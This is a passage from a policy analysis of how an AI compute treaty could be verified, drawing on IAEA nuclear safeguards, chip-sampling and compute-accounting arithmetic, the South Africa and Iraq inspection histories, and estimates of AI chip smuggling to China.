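Cochran goes further and disputes the goals themselves, arguing that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. His organization estimates that a technically advanced state could make a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kg of plutonium, and a state with little skill could make a 20-kiloton one with 6 kg. If he is right, a plant could lose enough material for several bombs without reaching the threshold.

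He also finds the time limits inconsistent. The agency estimates that a state can turn plutonium or uranium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, and Cochran thinks this is about right. He calculates that in July 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Yet the timeliness goal for the same material is one month. A state that diverts metal the day after an inspection could have the parts ready about three weeks before inspectors are due back. Cochran adds that inspectors visit less often than the goals require because of tight budgets and resistance from member states.

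Cochran recommends matching the goal to the conversion time, which would remove the inconsistency, but he doesn't believe it would give anyone time to act. In ten days the agency's staff could not finish a report to its governing board, let alone bring the matter to the UN Security Council. He concludes that countries without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or to run the plants that produce them. The detection deadline would then matter less, because a country that decided to cheat would start much further from having a bomb.

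Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, offers a partial defense. He says that the figure is a planning figure based on assumptions about the adversary, and that people misread it when they take it for the minimum needed to build a bomb or the amount in a typical one. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, Moore estimates, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change in the figure becomes a political fight among the states that fund the agency.

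This explains why the number has stayed in use but doesn't show that it is right, and Moore himself concedes there may be a "hole" in the system. Doubling the visits would also help little at a large reprocessing plant, where inspectors can't reliably detect even 8 kg by accounting.

The IAEA claims less for its safeguards than its critics demand. It accepts that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible assurances". It also aims to deter states through the risk of early detection, an effect it considers essentially impossible to quantify. A 20% risk may deter a state that cares a great deal about being caught. Miller, by contrast, thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by whether they met the detection goals, partly because the system's credibility depended on meeting them. Outsiders will hold an inspectorate to a number it publishes, even if the experts who proposed the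 number called it provisional.

### From facilities to states

Between 1988 and 1995 the agency turned its goals into uniform Safeguards Criteria, which set out what inspectors should check at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. The agency assumed that any state might have a hidden workshop for turning stolen material into bomb parts, so inspectors treated a given type of plant holding a given amount of plutonium the same way in every country.

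Uniform rules of this kind focused on declared sites. After the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq and elsewhere in the early 1990s, the agency began to look at each country as a whole. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state reports more of its nuclear activities and admits inspectors to more places. The agency started writing a separate plan for each state in the early 2000s, and since 2014 all new plans have followed its "state-level concept".

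To write such a plan, analysts first work out the routes the country could take to obtain one significant quantity. One route might be to divert used fuel from a declared reactor, extract the plutonium secretly at a declared plant and make it into metal at a hidden one. The analysts then set a performance target for detecting each step. The IAEA's example of a target is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. The plan still uses both numbers, the time and the probability, but they can now differ from one country to another.

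Six factors determine the differences:

- the state's agreements with the agency and the agency's past conclusions about it
- its nuclear industry and technical skills
- the quality of its own accounting
- the inspection methods the agency can use there
- its cooperation
- the agency's experience of working there

The agency insists that these factors are objective and that its analysis of the routes does not judge whether a state intends to cheat. This avoids insulting members by assigning each a starting probability of guilt. In practice, though, a good record has a similar effect to a low starting probability. Where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it may inspect some facilities less intensively, and the 2001 glossary also allowed longer timeliness goals.

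Such tailoring saves effort, but it gives up some of the equal treatment that makes fixed terms attractive. The plans are also internal documents, so a government can't easily check whether its rival got an easier one.

The most favorable finding the IAEA can make about a state is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This finding covers hidden sites as well as known ones, but the IAEA attaches no percentage to it. The agency can draw the conclusion only if the Additional Protocol is in force and a review of all its information has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that year, and 75 of them received the broader conclusion. For another 61, the agency could conclude only that declared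 material remained in peaceful use.

The agency has also tried to set targets for detecting undeclared nuclear activities. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, gathers from the agency's presentations that the targets would specify how often analysts at headquarters carry out a particular kind of study and, where possible, how often inspectors visit sites under the Additional Protocol. Arno, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tries out a method for choosing these frequencies on several fictional states with different nuclear skills, some with the protocol and some without. The method also covers which searches should come first, how deep each should go and how to follow up a suspicious finding.

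The frequency of searches is easy to plan and audit, but it measures effort. The IAEA glossary identifies two more facts needed to convert it into a detection probability: how long the evidence of a violation lasts, and how likely a search is to recognize it. Suppose building work at a secret plant is visible for 30 days, and an analyst who examines the right satellite image has a 60% chance of noticing it. One search every 90 days then has a 20% chance of detecting the work, and one every 30 days has a 60% chance. Inspectors can work out the equivalent of the 60% for declared plutonium by testing their instruments on known samples. This is harder for secret plants because the known examples are mostly ones that somebody found, and it is hard to estimate from those how many the same searches would miss.

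## Declared chips and what they were used for

Of the four AI claims, a count of declared chips is most like a nuclear inventory. Chips can be counted individually, like the fuel assemblies at a reactor, so none should be missing. Checking what the chips did is more like accounting for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, where a small percentage error can hide a large amount of material.

### Counting chips

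States send the IAEA an itemized list of the nuclear material at each facility. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a similar "Hardware Inventory Report" for data centers. It would list chips, servers, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems, and the inspectorate would keep it confidential. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand such reports.

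Suppose an agreement creates that power and a company lists *N* chips, but *r* of them are missing because the company has moved them elsewhere. Inspectors pick *n* chips from the list at random and go to look for them. Any one missing chip has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The inspectors notice nothing only if all *r* missing chips escape, which gives:

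Detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*

The formula is approximate because picking one chip slightly changes the odds for the others, but the error is tiny when only a small share of the chips is missing. The table applies the formula to a site with 100,000 chips. The pace of 100 checks a day is an invented figure.

| Chips missing | Checks needed for 95% detection | Days at 100 checks a day |
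|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 300 | 3 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,950 | 30 |
| 10 (0.01%) | 25,900 | 259 |

At this pace, a 90-day audit allows 9,000 checks, enough for a 95% chance of detecting a shortfall of 32 chips. Thirty-two H100s would take eight to ten years to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, so the audit is more than strict enough. If negotiators wanted a shorter window, they could calculate how much larger a shortfall would have to be for the audit to detect it with the same confidence.

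The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage shortfall depends little on the size of the site. At a site with a million chips, 300 checks still detect a 1% shortfall with 95% probability, but 1% is now 10,000 chips, enough to repeat R1's run in nine days. To detect 1,000 missing chips there, inspectors need about 3,000 checks. An agreement should therefore state the shortfall as a number of chips, since a fixed percentage allows more chips to go missing as data centers grow.

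The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize a missing chip whenever they check its slot. If the company fills empty slots with dummies that fool inspectors half the time, the inspectors need about 600 checks instead of 300. If the dummies fool them every time, no number of checks is enough. A company with two sites could truck chips from one to the other between visits, so that inspectors count them twice. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both sites at once or installing cameras at the first before they leave for the second.

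By sampling from the list, inspectors can discover only that listed chips are missing. To find unlisted chips in the building, they have to pick racks at random and check their contents against the list. Baker and colleagues would also have them compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

### Checking records of past work

In Shavit's 2023 proposal, chips save snapshots during training, and inspectors rerun parts of the training to check whether the company's account of it leads from one snapshot to the next. The idea of rerunning random segments came from a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues, who called it proof-of-learning. In 2023, Choi and colleagues showed how a company could forge such records and tested some defenses.

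Later proposals rely less on the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features in leading companies' hardware. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module. Owners usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker's team therefore pays particular attention to separate devices that observe chips from outside, which owners could add to existing data centers.

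Cankaya goes furthest in this direction. The main device in this design is a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable. Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model and receives an answer. The check then works as follows:

1. A tap on the cable between a group of chips and the outside world copies the traffic. It computes a hash of each batch of data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the contents. Only the hashes go to the inspectors.
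2. The company stores the original data, or whatever it needs to regenerate the data exactly. It also writes a log stating which hashes belong to which piece of work.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The company could not have known which ones they would pick.
4. The company loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data center. These computers hash the data again to confirm that nobody has altered it.
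5. The computers rerun the work and compare the result with the recorded answer. The fast processors doing the rerun never receive the recorded answer, so they can't simply copy it.
6. The company, the inspectors and a third party each supply some of the computers. A result leaves the room only if all three sets agree, and normally it confirms only that the work passed.

The company fails the check if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match its hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, the inspectors investigate, because the company may have lied about the work or there may have been a technical fault. They also investigate if the three sets of computers disagree.

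To check training, inspectors would pick two neighboring checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and rerun the training between them. Capturing the evidence is harder for training than for answering questions. When a model answers questions, a tap can monitor traffic at the edge of a group of a few hundred chips. Training may use a whole cluster, whose chips exchange enormous amounts of data, so Cankaya's approach would need either a perimeter around the entire cluster or taps on its internal cables. Those internal taps could probably record only random samples of the traffic.

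### How many reruns are enough

The same sampling arithmetic applies to records, but there are so many that Cankaya can ignore the total. If a share *p* of the records is false and rerunning a false record always exposes it, *n* reruns detect at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 reruns, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a company that falsified 0.1% of its records, whether it has a million records or a trillion.

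Cankaya also works out an example with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove mathematically that an answer came from a stated model without revealing the model's weights. This removes the need for the isolated computers. The proofs are slow, each taking about 803 seconds on one chip for a model with 13 billion parameters. But in a fleet of 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day, 100 chips set aside for proofs could check about 11,000 requests daily. A day without failures would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. If all requests need equal computation, that share corresponds to the work of 56 chips.

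Rerunning can also produce false alarms. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If an honest company's reruns fail by accident once in a thousand, it has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 reruns, the same chance as a company that falsified one record in a thousand. To keep the chance of a false alarm across all 3,000 reruns below 5%, accidental failures must happen less than once in about 58,000 reruns.

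Baker's team thinks inspectors could feasibly rerun a finished model and get exactly the same answers. The company would record the random numbers it used and which requests it processed together, and would do the arithmetic in whole numbers. Cankaya argues that ordinary arithmetic works too, provided the company records the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model. Genuine hardware errors are rare, and inspectors can repeat a failed check to rule them out.

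A harder problem is that a cheat can choose how many false records to create. Someone who wants to pass off several training runs as one can join their records end to end. Each part reruns correctly, and only the joins are false. If one of 10,000 segments contains a join, rerunning 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues conclude that random sampling can't solve this, and recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

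Choi's team proposed defenses against other forgeries. If the model's initial weights and the order of its training data come from a random process that inspectors can verify, a company can't prepare a data sequence that produces the result it wants. Inspectors can also check whether each checkpoint has partly memorized the data it supposedly just processed. But the data can't be randomly ordered when the model generates it during training, as happens in some reinforcement learning. The company could also submit training code that secretly overwrites the weights with values computed earlier. Baker's team lists possible countermeasures but notes that experiments so far have been limited and that new attacks may exist.

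### The compute balance

Reruns show that the company's records are true, but not that they are complete. A company could document its customer service faithfully and leave a hidden training run out of the log. To find missing work, Baker's team proposes compute accounting, which compares all the computation the chips did with the amount that verified records explain. It can take the same form as the material balance that the IAEA uses to calculate material unaccounted for:

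Compute unaccounted for = chip-hours available − idle chip-hours − chip-hours explained by verified work

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40% of an H100's assumed maximum. In a year, the chips have 876 million chip-hours available, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If they were idle for 86 million chip-hours and verified work accounts for 781 million, 9 million are unexplained. That is about 1% of the total, but it is enough for 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cover three training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's or one slightly larger than the 10²⁵ FLOP run that Shavit wanted to catch.

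In nuclear accounting, inspectors can measure the tanks again if a plutonium balance looks wrong. Compute accounting lacks this check, because past computation leaves behind only results and records, with no physical stock to remeasure.

Measuring the hours is fairly easy, because inspectors can put electricity meters on the equipment that powers each server and check for hidden cables or unmetered generators. Measuring how much work a chip did in an hour is much harder, because a chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical capacity, depending on the task and the quality of the software. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this.

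Inspectors could assume that the company ran its declared work efficiently and treat any excess hours as unexplained. This requires a good estimate of the efficiency it could have achieved. Suppose a company declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors think the best possible efficiency is 40%. They will accept that the run needed 6.9 million chip-hours. If the company's engineers actually reached 50%, the run took 5.6 million hours, leaving about 1.4 million for other work. If inspectors instead assume 50% and an honest company manages only 40%, they will treat about 1.4 million hours of legitimate work as unexplained. Baker's team suggests that inspectors could help such a company improve its software, but governments may be reluctant to help a rival's AI industry in this way.

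Inspectors can also estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw, but the energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, the temperature, the clock speed and the wear on the chip. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput varied by 1–2% over the day, so ignoring the time of day could produce an error as large as the gap in the example. Chips used for training also often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results, so inspectors must decide how many repeats to accept.

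Inspectors could also compare the detailed pattern of power use or network traffic with what the declared work should produce. A company might evade this check by compressing its declared work into fewer chip-hours while keeping the pattern intact, but Baker's team doesn't know how practical that would be. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be hard to make such methods work against a well-resourced state, although temporary access to the company's code would help.

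All three methods need reruns, because otherwise a company could invent work to fill the gap, for instance by claiming to have done the same job twice or by adding to the declared code calculations that its chips never performed. A tight compute balance also helps the reruns, because forging a convincing record may take a lot of computation.

### One percent of a growing total

Because the error is a percentage, more compute can be hidden at a larger site. The table uses the same chips as the example, and its last column gives the largest error that would keep the hidden compute below 10²⁵ FLOP a year.

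| Chips | Total in a year (FLOP) | Hidden by a 1% error (FLOP) | Error allowed for a 10²⁵ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.79% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.079% |

Faster chips have the same effect. A company that doubles the speed of its chips can hide twice as much computation within a 1% error, even if the number of chips stays the same. Since the computation needed for a given capability also falls over time, Baker's team expects external sensors to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, when governments can tolerate larger errors.

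Calculating the balance more often helps inspectors detect a short, intensive run. Over 90 days, the 100,000 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 1% of that is 3.1 × 10²⁴, slightly less than R1 required. But if inspectors underestimate the company's efficiency by the same 1% in every period, the company can keep 1,000 chips on a hidden run all year without raising an alarm. The errors add up, as they do with the badly calibrated meter at the plutonium plant.

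Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make unexplained computation less useful. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text needed to answer customers' questions, but not the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. A single group would need about two and a half years for a training run of R1's size at the speed assumed here. Inspectors could then tolerate a larger gap in the balance, at least if the agreement restricts only large training runs.

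Cankaya doubts that totals are enough for the agreements governments may want. The total number of operations reveals little about what the chips computed, so it would do little to verify a ban on using approved models for fraud or secret influence campaigns. Cankaya therefore wants a record that can identify every piece of work. A total could be enough for the narrower promise in the 90-day example, but at a site with a million chips its error would have to be below 0.1%, and nothing in Baker's analysis suggests that power meters can achieve that.

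To look for hidden work, inspectors in Cankaya's design could also fill a group's memory with random data and then test the machines on randomly chosen parts of it. If correct answers come back quickly enough, the memory has no room left for a secret model. The test would take tens of minutes for a whole group's main memory but hours for its built-in storage drives, during which the chips couldn't do their normal work.

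### When more samples stop helping

The sampling formula assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch a cheat. If the inspected party has found a way to make every tap of a certain type ignore some of the traffic, all the samples fail together. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it has. Then 3,000 reruns detect a 0.1% violation with a probability of about 93% instead of 95%, and no number of reruns can raise that above 98%. Inspectors could not meet a treaty target of 99%, even if the formula gave 99.99%.

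Adding an independent device raises this limit. If two types of tap each have a 2% chance of being compromised, and the chances are unrelated, the chance that both are compromised is only 0.04%. Cankaya therefore wants taps with parts from different supply chains that check each other's output. It is hard to know whether the chances are unrelated, because two devices may share an undiscovered design flaw. Cankaya warns that a state can also practice its attack in secret on a copy of the system and wait to use it until it works reliably. The 2% is therefore a judgment about the adversary, and inspectors can't reduce it by sampling for longer.

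Sampling also requires that someone kept the records. Hashes can prove that a record has changed, but they can't restore a deleted one. Under Cankaya's rules, a missing record counts as a failed check, which removes the incentive to delete incriminating data. But inspectors can't audit the months before they installed the tap, because there are no hashes from that period to check records against.

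Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add about 0.01% to the cost of answering users' questions. Privacy is the greater obstacle, since the prompts may contain medical data or state secrets. Baker's team suggests keeping the prompts for only a few days, or letting inspectors choose a sample from the hashes so that the company can delete the rest. For comparison, until May 2026 the US government asked civilian agencies with the highest level of security logging to keep full copies of network traffic for 72 hours. If a company deletes records after a week, inspectors have to draw a new sample every week, because an audit that begins in July can't check work done in April.

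Baker's team observes that a cheat will try to evade the check least likely to catch them, so that check's detection probability applies to the whole system. If inspectors would detect missing chips with 99% probability, false records with 95% and hidden work with 30%, they should expect to catch a careful cheat 30% of the time.

### What exists in 2026

Few of these components are ready. The table follows the inventories by Cankaya and Baker's team.

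| Status | Components |
|---|---|
| In ordinary use | Site inspections, security cameras, electricity meters, commercial network taps |
| Prototype or early test | Exact reruns of a small model; zero-knowledge proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model; memory wiping; an AI inspector that distinguishes training from other work by power and temperature readings |
| Proposed | Taps that two rival states would both accept; the isolated computers supplied by three parties; reliable tests for forged code; a complete system combining these parts |

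Commercial taps already operate at a large scale. Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. But taps for an AI agreement must resist sabotage by a government, which an exchange doesn't expect. Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at full speed on minimal hardware without software. Engineers are still investigating whether passive taps work on the fastest internal cables. They have also built a filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but only on a programmable switch, which is probably too easy to tamper with for use under a treaty.

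Cankaya hopes data centers could install the system within weeks or months, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware. These are design goals, and nobody has yet built the complete system. Nuclear arms control gives reason for caution about this timetable. Cankaya recounts that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics for warhead inspections that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The AI design avoids this problem by having each side trust only its own computers and compare the results. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected most verification methods to need years of research, but thought engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years.

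Manufacturing may cause further delay. To keep errors small, inspectors may need a sensor or tap for every chip, and Baker's team expects that this would mean making and installing millions of devices. One device per rack would be quicker but less precise.

Until the equipment is available, inspectors could rely more on people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and many people on a project that size might notice a false declaration. Baker's team thinks confidential interviews and rewards for whistleblowers could start with little preparation. But nobody can say how likely these measures are to expose a violation, because that depends on how few people a government needs to involve and how loyal those people are. An agreement signed in 2026 could therefore require a 95% chance of detecting a stated shortfall in chips, but inspectors would have no comparable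 way to calculate the chance of detecting a false declaration about what the chips had done.

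## Showing that no hidden compute exists

Inspectors can check declared chips or their past work by sampling from a list. A hidden data center is on no list, so inspectors have to search for it. If they find nothing, either the state is keeping its promise or it has put its chips somewhere the search can't reach. More time helps only if the search could eventually reach those chips.

### What a month of silence is worth

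Let *p* be a government's starting estimate that a hidden site exists. Coverage, *c*, is the chance that such a site is of a kind the inspectors' methods could find at all. If it is, each month of searching finds it with probability *d*. A hidden site can then survive *t* months in two ways: it was out of reach from the start, with probability 1 − *c*, or it was within reach and escaped every month, with probability *c*(1 − *d*)^*t*. Bayes' rule gives:

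Chance of a violation after *t* months of silence = *p*[(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *d*)^*t*] / (*p*[(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *d*)^*t*] + (1 − *p*))

The formula assumes that each month is an independent chance to find the site and that an honest state never ends up with an unresolved alarm against it.

This example uses invented inputs: a 20% starting estimate that a violation exists, coverage of 80% and a 30% chance of detection each month. After six months without a find, the chance of a violation falls to 6.8%. After twelve months it is 5.0%, and it eventually levels off at about 4.8%. Most of the reduction therefore comes in the first six months. An agreement that requires a 95% probability of compliance would have to wait 13 months, and a 99% requirement could never be met by waiting longer.

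The table keeps the other inputs and changes only the coverage.

| Coverage | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | With unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.6% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 8.6% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Inspectors learn about as much in six months with 90% coverage as in a year with 80%. They need at least 96% coverage to reach the 99% target, which takes 22 months at 96% coverage and ten months at 99%.

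In a window as short as 90 days, though, the monthly detection probability matters more than coverage. Doubling it to 60% lowers the three-month figure from 10.6% to 5.9%, whereas raising coverage from 80% to 99% lowers it only to 8.0%. Negotiators should therefore pay first for more searchers if the window is short, and for new kinds of search if it is long. The targets Arno describes for undeclared nuclear sites set how often analyses and visits happen, so they mainly raise *d*. Doing the same analysis twice as often doesn't help find a site that the analysis can't recognize.

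The formula's weak point is that nobody knows *c*. If a country has no hidden compute, a search with 50% coverage and one with 99% both find nothing, so inspectors can't infer their coverage from an empty result. The inspected party also chooses where to hide its chips. If it knows that analysts look for large new buildings with their own power lines, it can spread the chips among old warehouses. Coverage therefore has to mean the chance of reaching the sites a well-informed cheat would pick, which may be much lower than the share of all conceivable sites that inspectors can reach.

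### South Africa: counting from the source

The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa. From the late 1970s until early 1990, the country made highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant outside international safeguards. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the agency an inventory of its nuclear material at the end of October. If South Africa had left enough uranium for a bomb out of that inventory, inspectors could not have discovered the omission by sampling the declared stock.

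The inspectors therefore used the plant's old operating records to calculate how much uranium-235 had entered it in natural uranium, then checked whether the declared product and waste contained the same amount. In September 1992, the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team. They traced the uranium through the dismantling records, interviewed people who had worked on the bombs, visited the former weapons buildings and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. In September 1993, the agency concluded that the uranium balance was consistent with what the plant had consumed, allowing for the usual uncertainty in such data. It also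 found no sign that sensitive parts of the weapons program remained.

The agency took almost two years to get from the inventory to that conclusion, with no fixed closing date or percentage confidence threshold. The finding was believable because a material balance that starts at the plant can reveal missing uranium wherever it is hidden. No material balance can exclude a loss smaller than its margin of error. The method also depends on records that are honest, or at least hard to forge consistently over a decade.

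South Africa's conduct also helped. The government had given up its bombs voluntarily and let inspectors go anywhere "within reason", so most governments probably thought from the start that it was unlikely to be cheating. The inspectors did not discover the bombs on their own. Their 1992 finding about the material still held after de Klerk's speech only because the uranium from the bombs was already back in the declared stock.

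### Iraq: dates without an end

UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted on November 8, 2002, gave Iraq seven days to confirm that it would comply and 30 to declare all its weapons programs. Inspectors had to resume work within 45 days and update the Council 60 days after that. The resolution set no deadline for finishing the inspections and no standard for how sure the inspectors had to be.

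Inspections started on November 27, 2002, so the update was due on January 27, 2003. That day Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, listed questions that Iraq's declaration had left open. One was about 6,500 chemical bombs, which Iraq said its air force had used in the 1980s, though an Iraqi air force document suggested otherwise. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and had kept too few records to prove it. In February Blix warned against concluding that unaccounted-for weapons existed, but he could not rule them out.

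The nuclear inspectors were further along. On March 7, IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei reported that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons program. Such a program needs large plants and special materials, so inspectors could check more of the ways to hide it. Blix told the Council the same day that resolving the main remaining disarmament questions would take "months", not weeks or years. He wanted more documents and interviews, and Iraq had begun to dig up fragments of bombs it claimed to have destroyed. The inspectors left on March 18, after 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the US-led invasion began two days later.

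The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country for over a year. It concluded in its 2004 report that Iraq had essentially destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. Old chemical shells kept turning up, but no active stockpile was found. Iraq had complied on the weapons that mattered most to the Council, which explained the lack of evidence for them.

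The inspectors did establish that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile flew farther than the UN allowed, and they were supervising the destruction of dozens of these missiles when they had to leave. But governments interpreted the same lack of finds in opposite ways, partly because Iraq had deceived inspectors before 1991 and for years afterward. Under the formula, with the invented coverage and detection rates used earlier, four months without a find would lower a government's estimate from 20% to 9%. An estimate that started at 80% would still be 61%, and even unlimited time would lower it only to 44%.

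Blix's extra months might have been more useful than the formula suggests, because he wanted to spend them on documents, excavations and interviews, which could address questions that more site visits couldn't. It is unclear whether any result would have changed Washington's decision. Resolution 1441 set dates for the reports, but each government judged them by its own standard of proof.

### How many chips already escape

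For AI chips, the equivalent of South Africa's enrichment plant is the chip factory. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors could start from total production, subtract the chips they have located and treat the remainder as the most that could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten's count of chips with a known owner is a first attempt at this calculation. Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory, because they pass through server makers, cloud companies and brokers, and some end up where they shouldn't.

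American export controls give an idea of how many. Since 2022, the United States has required a license to export the highest-performance chips and has by default refused it for shipments to China, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled to China through the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's.

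Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first estimates how many chips are diverted from legitimate trade. Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total for claims that may be false or overstated and raised it for undetected smuggling. The second estimates sales in China's gray market by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 vendors in 2024. For most periods, Epoch AI used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year, and it assumed that about four-fifths of all smuggled chips pass through these vendors.

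| Method | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legitimate trade | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of the others because Epoch AI averaged the two estimates. The narrowing is justified to the extent that their errors are independent. But the two estimates share some cases and rely on the same newspaper investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Epoch AI's result also agrees fairly well with two earlier estimates, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one from the newsletter ChinaTalk. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk built its figure on the CNAS one and Epoch AI took much of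 its vendor model from CNAS.

Most of the uncertainty about the amount of smuggling comes from not knowing what share of it is detected. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. It chose the median partly by analogy with the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). For the same set of allegations, a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate, and Epoch AI says that there isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

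### Two large cases and many small ones

Two companies account for about 90% of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

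The other case works like a material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000, over a third of the imports, unaccounted for. Where they went is still unproven, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have reached China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has a web of owners who may have ties to China.

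Smaller movements of chips are harder to detect. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data and found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, those shipments would bring the total to about 500 chips, around a thousandth of the number that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. A similar search of public records would therefore be a poor basis for concluding that a country has no hidden compute.

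Visits to buyers don't always help either. Epoch AI lists all 2,400 chips in one broker's order as diverted, even though the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Diversion methods can be simple. CNAS (2025) reports that sellers used foreign shell companies and relabeled shipments as tea or toys.

These numbers don't apply directly to a treaty. The smuggled chips are hidden from American customs officials but not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could declare them if it signed an agreement. Selling them is legal in China, so vendors advertise and journalists can count them, but a secret state project would not advertise. On the other hand, treaty inspectors could examine sales records and visit data centers inside China, which export-control officers mostly can't do.

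### The hidden share in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, estimates what a determined state could hide from a treaty partner. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, put factories under joint audit and move nearly all chips to data centers that both can inspect. A supplement on covert projects supposes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that China could then hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The figure of 98.5% traceable chips in *Introducing Plan A* corresponds to the pessimistic end of this range.

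The estimate depends heavily on the United States carrying out the scenario's policies competently and on a high bar for detection. A diversion counts as undetected unless there is "unambiguous evidence" of it, even if the United States strongly suspects it. The range covers only acquiring the chips, which the supplement treats as a separate step from staying hidden afterward. An informant, a spy or an unexplained power load could still expose the project later, and the scenario's team thinks it very likely that something would. The team expects lie detectors and better monitoring of AI systems to help by 2040. Its members disagreed about this part of the work and still describe it as quite uncertain.

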